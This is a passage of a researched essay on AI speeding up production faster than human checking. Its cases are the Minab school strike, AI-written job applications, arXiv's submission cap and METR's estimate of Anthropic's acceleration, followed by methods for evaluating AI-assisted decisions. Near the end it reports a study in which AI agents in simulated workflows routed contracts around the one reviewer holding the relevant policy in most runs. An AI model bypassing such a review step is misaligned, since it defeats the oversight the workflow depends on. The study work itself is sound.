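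The figures are invented, and no source gives the number of outdated records among the real targets. There is some tentative evidence of overload. One person familiar with the targeting process told the Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Centcom. Three others said that older targets might have missed a fresh review because of the campaign's speed and scale.

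However, the pace of that first day cannot fully explain the school strike. The US had been preparing target lists for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the school's record had been wrong for about ten years. Analysts could have corrected it at any time in those years without delaying any strikes.

The law of war also limits how far speed can excuse a missed check, since it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026), a statement from March, that the use of outdated intelligence shows the US failed to take those precautions. A commander might reply that nobody could feasibly recheck 1,000 targets in a day. That defence would be stronger if troops were under attack and could not choose the pace, but the US had planned the start of this war and could have begun with fewer targets.

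### Whether AI was to blame

In the weeks after the strike, several sources rejected the idea that AI had caused it. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites such as the Minab base came from lists that people had compiled over many years. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because even Iranian business listings included the school. The officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was probably not responsible.

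The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof takes a similar position in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), which compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other killed ten civilians in 2021 after the military misidentified them.

According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's September account, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that this overreliance involved some Centcom staff expecting Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps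 in the intelligence.

These accounts are compatible. Semafor's sources said that people had created the false record and failed to correct it. Bloomberg's sources were explaining why nobody caught it, partly because staff trusted software to do a check it was not doing. Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight on how staff used Maven, because it drew on officials involved in the review and came after the investigator had submitted a report in April, while Semafor published its article in March.

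Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If the target platform issued warnings and commanders bypassed them, it seems odd that staff were waiting for warnings from Maven. The reports do not make clear whether they describe the same system. One program may have flagged old records while people working in another assumed that the absence of a warning meant the data was current. Senior commanders may also have known about warnings that their staff never saw.

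Some of the criticism of AI goes beyond the evidence. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that the model helps intelligence officers identify points of interest and does not create targets directly. No published evidence shows that either Claude or Maven first proposed the school. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Maven's error rate in recognising objects doesn't help explain the strike either. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are old, and the strike's planners were using a stored label for a building whose location they knew.

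AI might even have prevented the strike. Reviewers who notice something odd about a target can commonly ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images of it, but a reviewer who trusts an outdated record has little reason to ask. Software could instead compare every target with recent images and public maps, whether or not a reviewer was suspicious. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hope for checks of this kind. Somebody would still have to act on the results. Clinicians in Nairobi left many of AI Consult's red alerts unresolved until Penda changed how they worked, and a commander in a hurry may also leave a warning about a target unresolved.

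### Bad information, a bad system or too little time to check

In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026), a professor of management, separates two kinds of failure that he thinks public debate confuses. One is imperfect information, where the data are faulty and a person using them would probably go wrong too. The other is an imperfect system, where the data are right but the software produces a bad conclusion. For example, after fighters misuse one civilian vehicle, the software might classify every similar vehicle as a military target. Santoro puts Minab under imperfect information, reasoning that anyone who looked the building up in the database would have made the same mistake.

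The distinction helps with choosing repairs. Correcting the label on the school and retraining a model that misclassifies vehicles are separate repairs, and neither would fix the other problem. Santoro therefore wants every investigation to examine both the data and the system before it closes.

"Imperfect information" describes the target database well, but not everything the military knew. The analyst's note was correct, and if CNN's sources are right, so were the warnings about old data. The people who needed this information either did not receive it or did not wait to use it. Santoro partly allows for this by holding verification staff and database managers responsible, and he recommends stricter checks and more frequent updates.

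His two categories do not separately identify a process that approves targets faster than it can check them. Every row of the table above assumes that 1% of the records are wrong and that the planning software never malfunctions, yet the number of mistaken targets ranges from 0.1 to 9.1. The difference comes from how many targets the military approves for each check it can make. Santoro comes close to this point when he warns that algorithms can turn one flawed input into many flawed decisions more quickly. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) goes further and argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make military and legal judgements.

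This third kind of failure needs a separate remedy, a limit on the pace. The military could hold back any target with an overdue record until somebody has cleared it, even if that means fewer strikes on the first day. Slowing down could do serious harm. Two of the Post's sources said the campaign's speed had reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which may have saved lives. But a day's delay usually matters less for a fixed site, such as a building, than for a mobile weapon.

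Minab fits this description only in part. If analysts could not keep up with the list, target planning moved faster than the checks on it. If commanders saw the warnings and decided not to wait, more analysts might have made no difference, and a rule that commanders could not waive would have been a better safeguard. CNN's reporting supports the second explanation more directly, while the evidence of overload comes mostly from people describing what may have happened.

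Such a mistake can happen without AI or a thousand targets a day. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. At Minab, some staff apparently made the same assumption about Maven. The software added another step at which they could assume the checking had already been done, and the faster campaign created more chances for the error to recur.

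### The unpublished review

The US military did not complete its usual damage assessment, a standard way to learn from a strike. Within a week, the first two stages indicated that American forces were responsible, Cohen reports. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources added that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what those involved in the strike had told investigators, although these accounts could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

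A US official disputed that interpretation. The official said an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military.

Centcom was also poorly equipped to find out whether Minab was an isolated case. In May, Cooper said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, and that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. Airwars, a British monitoring group, has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran involving civilian casualties. The Pentagon abandoned its own project for a database of civilian harm in 2025, so it cannot easily tell how many other strikes relied on outdated information.

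In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to an October Bloomberg report, relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Hegseth's advisers had told staff to keep the review closed until after 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December 2026. Publication could settle whether anyone vetted the school's record before the strike, who saw the warnings, and what staff believed Maven had checked for them.

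## Job applications, preprints and code: faster production and the checks that follow

Some accounts of the Minab strike suggest that planners approved targets faster than analysts could recheck the records. AI can create a similar problem in civilian work by making letters, papers and code much easier to produce while people still have to check them. When these tasks were laborious, doing one well also revealed something about the person who did it, and institutions learned this without a separate check. AI can take that information away.

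### What a tailored letter used to show

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief cover letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024 and 2.7 million applications for them. They compared jobs posted before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

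Employers on the site nearly always choose among strangers. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* (Tuck School of Business), Galdin says that they receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable. Before ChatGPT, cover letters provided some of that information, even though freelancers spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter.

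The explanation comes from the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that an action can signal ability if it costs able people less than others. Suppose that a tailored letter raises an applicant's chance of getting a job from 2% to 5%, and that the job would leave the applicant $100 better off. The letter is then worth $3 on average. If writing it costs a strong coder $2 of time and a weak coder $4, only the strong coder will write one, and an employer can tell them apart by who sends a tailored letter. If a language model cuts the cost to a few cents for both, both will send one, and the employer can no longer tell them apart this way, even though the weak coder's letter is better than before.

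To test whether this happened, Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, grade the letters on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the job post and avoided stock phrases. Scores ran from 0 to 18, and the criteria for tailoring counted double. A letter nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT, a given freelancer scored higher on letters that took longer to write. Among freelancers who won a job, those whose letters scored 3 points higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Accounting for the time spent on the application removed about two fifths of that link, so the letter was useful partly because it revealed effort.

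### What changed after ChatGPT

The table shows what the researchers observed. In the right-hand column, the letter scores and the two results based on them cover only jobs posted after 26 March 2024. A "better letter" scores one standard deviation higher than another, which was about 3 points before ChatGPT.

| Observed result | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
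| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Gain in five-star completion for 3 more points | 5 percentage points | About zero |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Share of jobs filled, compared with before | 100% | 97% |
| Share of jobs completed, compared with before | 100% | 99% |

The later sample is smaller, with 1,659 winning applications compared with 8,185 earlier, but this does not explain the drop in five-star completion. Even the top of the later figure's 95% confidence interval is less than a third of the earlier figure.

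Letters written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, averaged 11.9 points. Among these, the letters that took longer scored lower. Time spent on the application still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers could no longer tell from the letter how much time an applicant had spent.

A manager who watched only the last two rows would have noticed almost no change, because the shares of jobs filled and completed stayed nearly the same. Those totals do not show which freelancers got the work.

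Galdin and Silbert relied on a model for that. They used the data from before ChatGPT to estimate how able the freelancers were, what the work cost them and how much employers would pay for ability. When they then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

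The shift is this large for two reasons. Visible facts such as reputation and country explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so without the letter employers choose more by price. Abler freelancers also tend to have higher costs. In the simulation, average pay falls by 5%. Employers end up no worse off because lower prices make up for weaker work, so the freelancers bear the loss.

The real shift may be smaller. The simulation removes all the information from letters, but employers still gave them some weight in 2024. Nobody tested the freelancers, so their ability is also an estimate, inferred from their prices and effort. The completion rate hardly changed, though it might have fallen if employers were hiring weaker coders. Language models may have helped weaker coders to finish, or completion may be too crude a measure of quality. The change in who gets hired is therefore still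 a prediction, although the fall in the value of letters is well established on this site.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations, because they mostly improved standard passages that recruiters care less about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using such models placed more value on good letters written by people. Letters that take effort to write might therefore remain a useful signal where employers can tell whether a person or a model wrote them, which they cannot do on Freelancer.com.

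Galdin and Silbert expect that easier writing can also help a market when the writer wants to inform rather than persuade, as when an employer describes a job more fully. They suggest that when applicants compete for scarce work, employers could rely more on short trial contracts and judge applicants by the work they do.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

The labour of writing also used to limit how much people submitted to arXiv, a website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post preprints, which are papers that usually haven't been peer reviewed yet. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so the moderators had to restrain only the few people who far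 exceeded it.

AI tools have raised that limit. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

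Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement published by the technology journalist Gault (2026) that a fairly small number of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it and the research is of sufficient interest, but its staff say many submissions now fall short. They describe "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense papers written by AI.

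A small shortage of moderators can cause delays this long. Suppose that volunteers can check 38,000 papers a month and 40,000 arrive. The queue grows by 2,000 papers a month and reaches 12,000 after six months. A new paper then waits more than nine days, even if it is excellent and would take a minute to approve.

arXiv had already tried several narrower measures. In late 2025 it stopped taking computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. The Decoder noted at the time that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks of its own. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work.

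From 1 October 2026, each arXiv submitter may send up to two new papers per calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls these limits a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

Submissions to arXiv rose despite the limit, reaching a record 42,152 papers in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One reason may be a gap in the rule that the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed the day after the rule took effect. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns submitting.

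The October total does not prove that the limit failed, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. A limit per person also cannot stop growth that comes from more people sending one or two papers each. The limit's stated aim was to share moderators' time more fairly, and the total is weak evidence of whether it did. Better evidence would be how long ordinary authors now wait and how much of the moderators' time still goes to the most prolific ones.

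Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to the spare time of volunteers. Researchers who run AI-assisted analyses overnight can move from one question to the next in days, and she regards the result as human science because people still choose the questions. Rejected papers also count towards the monthly two, so a mistaken rejection does more harm. Her objection identifies a real weakness of the rule. It applies regardless of quality, so it delays a researcher with three sound results as much as someone with three worthless ones. But judging quality takes volunteer time, which arXiv is short of, and without a limit, careful authors have to wait behind careless ones.

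### Why 45 times as much code need not mean 45 times the progress

Software developers face the same problem inside a single team, where colleagues usually review and test code before the team uses it. A formula known as Amdahl's law describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. It comes from an argument that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about machines with several processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

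total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The part in the outer brackets is the new total time as a fraction of the old one. In an imaginary 100-hour project, engineers spend 50 hours writing code and 50 hours deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, so p is 0.5.

| Arrangement | Hours writing code | Hours on everything else | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Writing 45 times faster | 1.1 | 50 | 1.96 |
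| Writing takes no time | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Writing 45 times faster, more code to review | 1.1 | 70 | 1.41 |
| Writing 45 times faster, everything else twice as fast | 1.1 | 25 | 3.83 |

Making the writing 45 times faster almost doubles the speed of the project, and no further improvement in writing could more than double it. The fourth row departs from the formula, which assumes the rest of the work stays the same. If engineers use the faster tool to write more code, their colleagues may have more to read, which would cancel part of the gain.

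Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

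METR's figure is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it is based on an index of benchmark scores that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

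Putting 45 and 2 into Amdahl's formula does not establish that writing code used to take up about half of Anthropic's research. The first number measures code per engineer, which can rise because engineers write longer programs or attempt things they would once have skipped. The second measures how quickly test scores improve, which also depends on computing power, new ideas and staff size. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. The two comparisons also start from different periods. Even without these problems, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would put the share of work that became faster anywhere between 24% and 68%.

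The formula therefore illustrates how one kind of output can rise enormously while the final result rises much less. It does not show that review, or anything else, is holding Anthropic back.

### Using AI to check as well as to produce

An obvious reply to the worry about bottlenecks is that AI could speed up the other work too. In the last row of the table, AI also halves the time engineers spend on everything else, and the imaginary project takes 26 hours instead of 51.

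METR's findings give this reply some support. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. If human review were about to become a hard limit there, signs of it might have appeared in the company's data or in the roughly 15 staff interviews. However, much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica cautions that it may not apply to more complex work. A moderator deciding whether a paper adds anything to its field, for example, has no equivalent of the tests a computer can run on code in seconds.

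The Swedish breast screening trial is more direct evidence that software can shorten checking without making it worse, since radiologists there found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. But unlike tumours, job applicants and authors adapt to get past the software, and they can use the same language models as the people who check their work.

Galdin and Silbert used a model to grade about 1.6 million cover letters from Freelancer.com. In a small comparison, its grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other. An employer could use such a program to read all 63 applications for a job. Before ChatGPT, the grades would have helped predict who would do good work. By 2024 they predicted almost nothing, so the program would only have helped the employer read uninformative letters faster. A trial task or a check of past work would provide new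 information but take longer.

arXiv's planned moderation tools could run into the same difficulty. Software that recognises five papers cut from one study would save moderators time, because it compares the papers' content. Software that rewards fluent prose would mostly reward authors who use AI to write.

A model that reviews code written by a similar model may miss the same errors, much as a witness can repeat the mistake of a facial recognition search.

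Outside checks are more independent, but they take time. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. If the estimate of doubled speed is right, Anthropic's models improved in that time as much as they once would have in about 22 weeks. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information before publication. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

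## How to test a whole process

METR needed more than eleven weeks at one company to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Testing a whole process is a larger job, because the tester has to follow cases from entry until the institution has corrected its mistakes. Benchmarks do not replace this work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a new set of benchmarks but also calls it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the workflows in which people will use it.

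An imaginary benefits agency can show what such a test involves. The agency receives a million claims a year. A program scores each claim for signs of fraud and flags 120,000 of them. An officer reviews every flagged claim, and the officers deny 100,000.

### Six steps for a fraud tool

1. Draw the process from entry to remedy. The drawing begins with the claim form and ends when someone whom the agency wrongly denied has received the missing money. It gives the legal power behind each step, so that a lawyer can challenge it. Australian lawyers found Robodebt's central fault on paper, before the scheme began.

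2. State the purpose and the comparison process. The purpose is to pay people who are entitled and to refuse those who are not. Before it had the tool, the agency picked claims for review from tip-offs and random checks, so that is the comparison, and not a world without checks.

3. Choose the endpoints. Useful ones are wrong denials, wrong payments, the time an entitled household waits for its money, and staff hours. "Money saved" is a poor endpoint if the agency counts every denied claim as a saving, because each wrong denial then improves the figure.

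4. Measure each handoff, by following a sample of claims through every step.

5. Randomise where possible, so that the old and new processes handle similar claims.

6. Keep monitoring after launch, with a random sample of finished cases every month and a rule, written in advance, for when to suspend the tool.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises officials to consider evaluation as early as possible when designing an AI project. One practical reason is that once every office has switched to the new tool, none is left using the old process for comparison. The 2024 edition by Frontier Economics, a consultancy, includes a worked example of an AI system that helps officials assess grant applications.

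The fourth step can be the least expensive and most informative. Suppose the agency tracks 1,000 flagged claims. It writes to each claimant for documents and denies the claim if the officer has seen none by the deadline.

| What happened | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The letter never arrived | 100 | Denied |
| The letter arrived, but the claimant did not reply in time | 300 | Denied |
| The claimant replied, but the officer did not open the reply | 200 | Denied |
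| The officer read the reply and found it insufficient | 233 | Denied |
| The officer read the reply and accepted it | 167 | Paid |

Of the 833 denials, 600 were based on a missing or unread reply. Keeping addresses current and requiring officers to open the post would remove half of this weakness, but a better fraud score would not fix it.

### Randomising claims, officers or offices

To randomise, the agency can draw lots for each claim, for each officer or for each office.

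Assigning claims at random requires the fewest claims, because every officer works both with and without the score and serves as their own comparison. But officers carry habits from one claim to the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three such habits. Someone who sees a score on only some cases may ignore it to treat all cases alike, so the trial underestimates the effect of showing the score every time. People may also respond less to the program as it flags more cases than they can handle, or as they see it make mistakes. Raji and Liu derived these effects mathematically and simulated them, so the size of the effects in a real office is unknown.

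Drawing lots for officers avoids mixing the two ways of working, and the Kenyan researchers randomised clinical officers for this reason. Drawing lots for offices goes further. It suits a tool that changes something the officers share, such as the queue of claims or the appeals desk. As in the Kenyan trial, this clustering makes the result less precise. A trial of n claims is worth only this many independent ones:

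n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of claims per officer or office, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between officers or between offices. With 40,000 claims and ρ at 0.01:

| What the agency randomises | Units | Claims per unit | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Officers | 200 | 200 | 13,400 |
| Offices | 8 | 5,000 | 780 |

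The agency should therefore randomise claims if officers can keep the two processes apart, and randomise officers if they cannot. It should randomise offices only if it has many of them or has no other choice.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help. About 69% randomised the decision-makers, 19% the individual decisions and 4% groups of decision-makers. Only a quarter took place in real settings, and only 18.6% examined whether the effect changed as people got used to the algorithm. An AI tool screened the studies and one researcher corrected its work, so the percentages may be slightly off.

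To fill that gap, Wang and Baiocchi split the full effect of a tool into an immediate effect, which appears the first time someone uses it, and a habituation effect, which builds up with use. In the fraud office, the tool might at first prevent 5 wrong denials per 100 flagged claims. After six months the officers trust it more and open fewer replies, which adds 4 wrong denials. The full effect is then:

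5 − 4 = 1

A trial that reports only the combined effect might lead the agency to drop a useful tool, when the remedy is to change how officers use it. To separate the two effects, Wang and Baiocchi have some staff start using the tool at different times, some use it throughout, and some never use it. Others stop using it at different times, which shows whether they have lost skill by relying on it.

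If the agency cannot randomise at all, it can compare claims that scored just above and just below the threshold for a flag. Researchers used this method to study Wisconsin's dropout labels.

### The Dane County trial

Wisconsin was also the site of a rare field experiment on pretrial risk scores. After an arrest in Dane County, a judicial officer decides whether the person may leave on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or must deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation, which the officer can ignore.

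*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Greiner and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived and the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. This was close to assigning each case at random. The researchers found no sign that seeing the score in one case affected decisions in others, although they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

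The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and its final results are in Danser, Greiner and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). The score changed decisions but barely changed outcomes. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the judicial officer could see the score, compared with 58% when the officer could not. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

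Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations, neither of them certain. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly. And bail itself changed little, because they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Suppose the score changes 13 decisions in 100 from a signature bond to cash bail, and 5% of those people respond to the change. It then prevents:

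13 × 0.05 = 0.65

That is less than one case of misconduct per 100 people, no matter how accurate the score is. Checking predictions against outcomes could have shown that the score was weak, but not that bail had little effect.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes from this kind of result. A risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, so, like Wisconsin's dropout scores, it does not show whom an intervention would help. It cannot distinguish people whom bail would deter from those who would offend either way, or people who would stay out of trouble either way from those whom bail would push into crime. Similarly, a fraud score may rank two claims equally even though a phone call would settle one and not affect the other.

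Imai and colleagues also report on a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The trial randomised defendants rather than cases, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. Utah's judges were harsher than the recommendations based on the score. When they did not see the score, they imposed cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases. When they saw it, they did so in 46.1%. In Dane County the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge. Each place uses its own formula to convert scores into recommendations, which may explain part of the difference, but a county cannot assume that the tool will shift its judges' decisions in the same direction as elsewhere.

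The modest results in Dane County are not unusual. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on AI in criminal courts and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Judge alone, judge with the score, score alone

A researcher can't tell which arrangement decides best without knowing which decisions were wrong. The error is visible if a judge releases someone whom police then arrest again, but if the judge orders cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

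*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to avoid part of this problem. The next table uses invented figures, with 1,000 cases in each group.

| Decision and result | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 600 | 590 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 270 |

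H is the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows H, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned to them at random. The judge alone orders needless bail for H − 600 people, and the judge with the score does so for H − 590. Whatever H is, the judge with the score makes 10 more needless bail orders and 10 fewer mistaken releases, so the total number of errors stays the same.

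In the interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, showing the judge the score increased agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

The score never decided a case alone, so comparing it with the judge requires estimating what would have happened if it had. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 cases the judge gave a signature bond although the score recommended bail, and that 160 of these people had no new arrest. The score would have been wrong about those 160, and the judge was wrong about the other 40. In another 90 cases the judge ordered bail although the score recommended release. Let x be the unknown number of those 90 whom police would have arrested again if released.

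| Errors where the two disagree | Score alone | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| In general | 160 + x | 40 + (90 − x) |
| If x = 0, the best case for the score | 160 | 130 |
| If x = 90, the worst case for the score | 250 | 40 |

In this example, the score makes between 30 and 210 more errors than the judge, depending on what we assume. Such limits do not always show which of the two makes fewer errors, and they are tightest when the judge and the score mostly agree.

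Using tighter limits of this kind, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have ordered needless bail more often than the judge did. The 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that the score would also have made more errors overall when the outcome was new violent crime. For new arrests of any kind, the data favour the judge only if a needless bail order counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release that ends in a new arrest; otherwise they favour neither.

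This method evaluates a decision only by what the person would have done on a signature bond. It does not measure whether bail would have prevented the offence, which seems to have been the larger problem in Dane County.

The fraud agency faces selective labels too, because it discovers fraud only where officers look. Nobody knows how many of the 880,000 unflagged claims were fraudulent. The agency should therefore also send a small random sample of them for review. Otherwise, it may train the next version of the program on records that depend on which claims the current version flagged.

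### What appeals can and cannot count

Appeals alone don't reliably show how many denials are wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people denied by the fraud agency appeal, and the appeal panel overturns 800 of those denials. A critic might conclude that 80% of all denials are wrong, while the agency might reply that it has found only 800 errors in 100,000 denials.

Neither figure is justified. Even if the panel is always right, the other 99,000 denials might all be correct or all be wrong:

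lowest share = 800 ÷ 100,000 = 0.8%

highest share = (800 + 99,000) ÷ 100,000 = 99.8%

People who appeal differ from people who do not. They may have stronger cases, better records or help from a lawyer, while others may not know that they can appeal. A fall in appeals could mean that the agency has improved, or that it has made the appeal form harder to find.

A random audit narrows the range. If auditors investigate n unappealed denials and find that a share p is wrong, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

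1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 400 files the margin is at most 4.9 percentage points, and it reaches that size only if half the denials are wrong. Suppose the auditors find 60 errors, or 15%. The margin is then 3.5 points, and the estimate for all denials is:

(800 + 0.15 × 99,000) ÷ 100,000 = 15.7%

The auditors need to contact claimants, get payslips and establish what each person was entitled to. Rereading the file is not enough. Someone who checked a Robodebt case against the averaged tax figure would have confirmed the debt even if it was wrong. If the auditors cannot reach the claimants in 80 of the 400 cases, the error rate is uncertain by up to 20 percentage points, because all or none of those cases might be wrong.

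*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) describes the same mistake with self-driving cars. American manufacturers must report certain crashes, but the reports do not adjust for distance driven. A company with more cars on the road can therefore report more crashes even if its cars are safer. The reports are useful for noticing incidents, just as the 800 successful appeals give the fraud agency cases to learn from, but they are a poor basis for comparing the safety of two systems.

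### When good results hide a broken safeguard

A process may be unsound even if an audit finds very few wrong denials. Officers might get accurate results by searching bank accounts they have no legal power to search, or a safeguard may have stopped working without consequences so far.

Ma and colleagues observed such a safeguard in one of their simulated businesses. AI agents had to send a contract to a suitable reviewer, but only one reviewer had access to the company policy needed to judge it. In 149 of 240 runs (62.1%), the agents sent the contract to somebody else. The failure continued through every later stage to approval in only 6 runs. Someone who counted only these complete failures would give the workflow a success rate of 97.5% and would not notice that the agents usually bypassed the reviewer who had the policy.

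That matters because the later steps may change. If the business removes one to save time, failures that step used to stop could get through. In the fraud agency, the equivalent check is to record how often a disputed claim reaches an officer with both the documents and the authority to approve it.

All ten models in the experiment bypassed the reviewer, in 17% to 92% of their runs. Of the changes that Ma and colleagues tried, removing time pressure helped most. They also used AI agents to diagnose and repair five workflows with different weaknesses, then ran each repaired workflow 20 more times with a single model. The original failures occurred in 3 of these 100 runs. In the 20 runs of the contract workflow, the contract never went to the wrong reviewer, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. New audits of the repaired workflows also produced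 30 other findings, so a repair needs its own test.

### Readiness checks and field tests

An institution can foresee some problems before any claimant is involved. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) suggests checking whether the institution is ready for a particular tool, as well as whether the tool works. The check has five parts, which are easy to apply to the fraud agency.

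| Area | Question for the fraud agency |
|---|---|
| Approvals and daily work | Who can stop the launch, and does the tool fit the way officers handle claims? |
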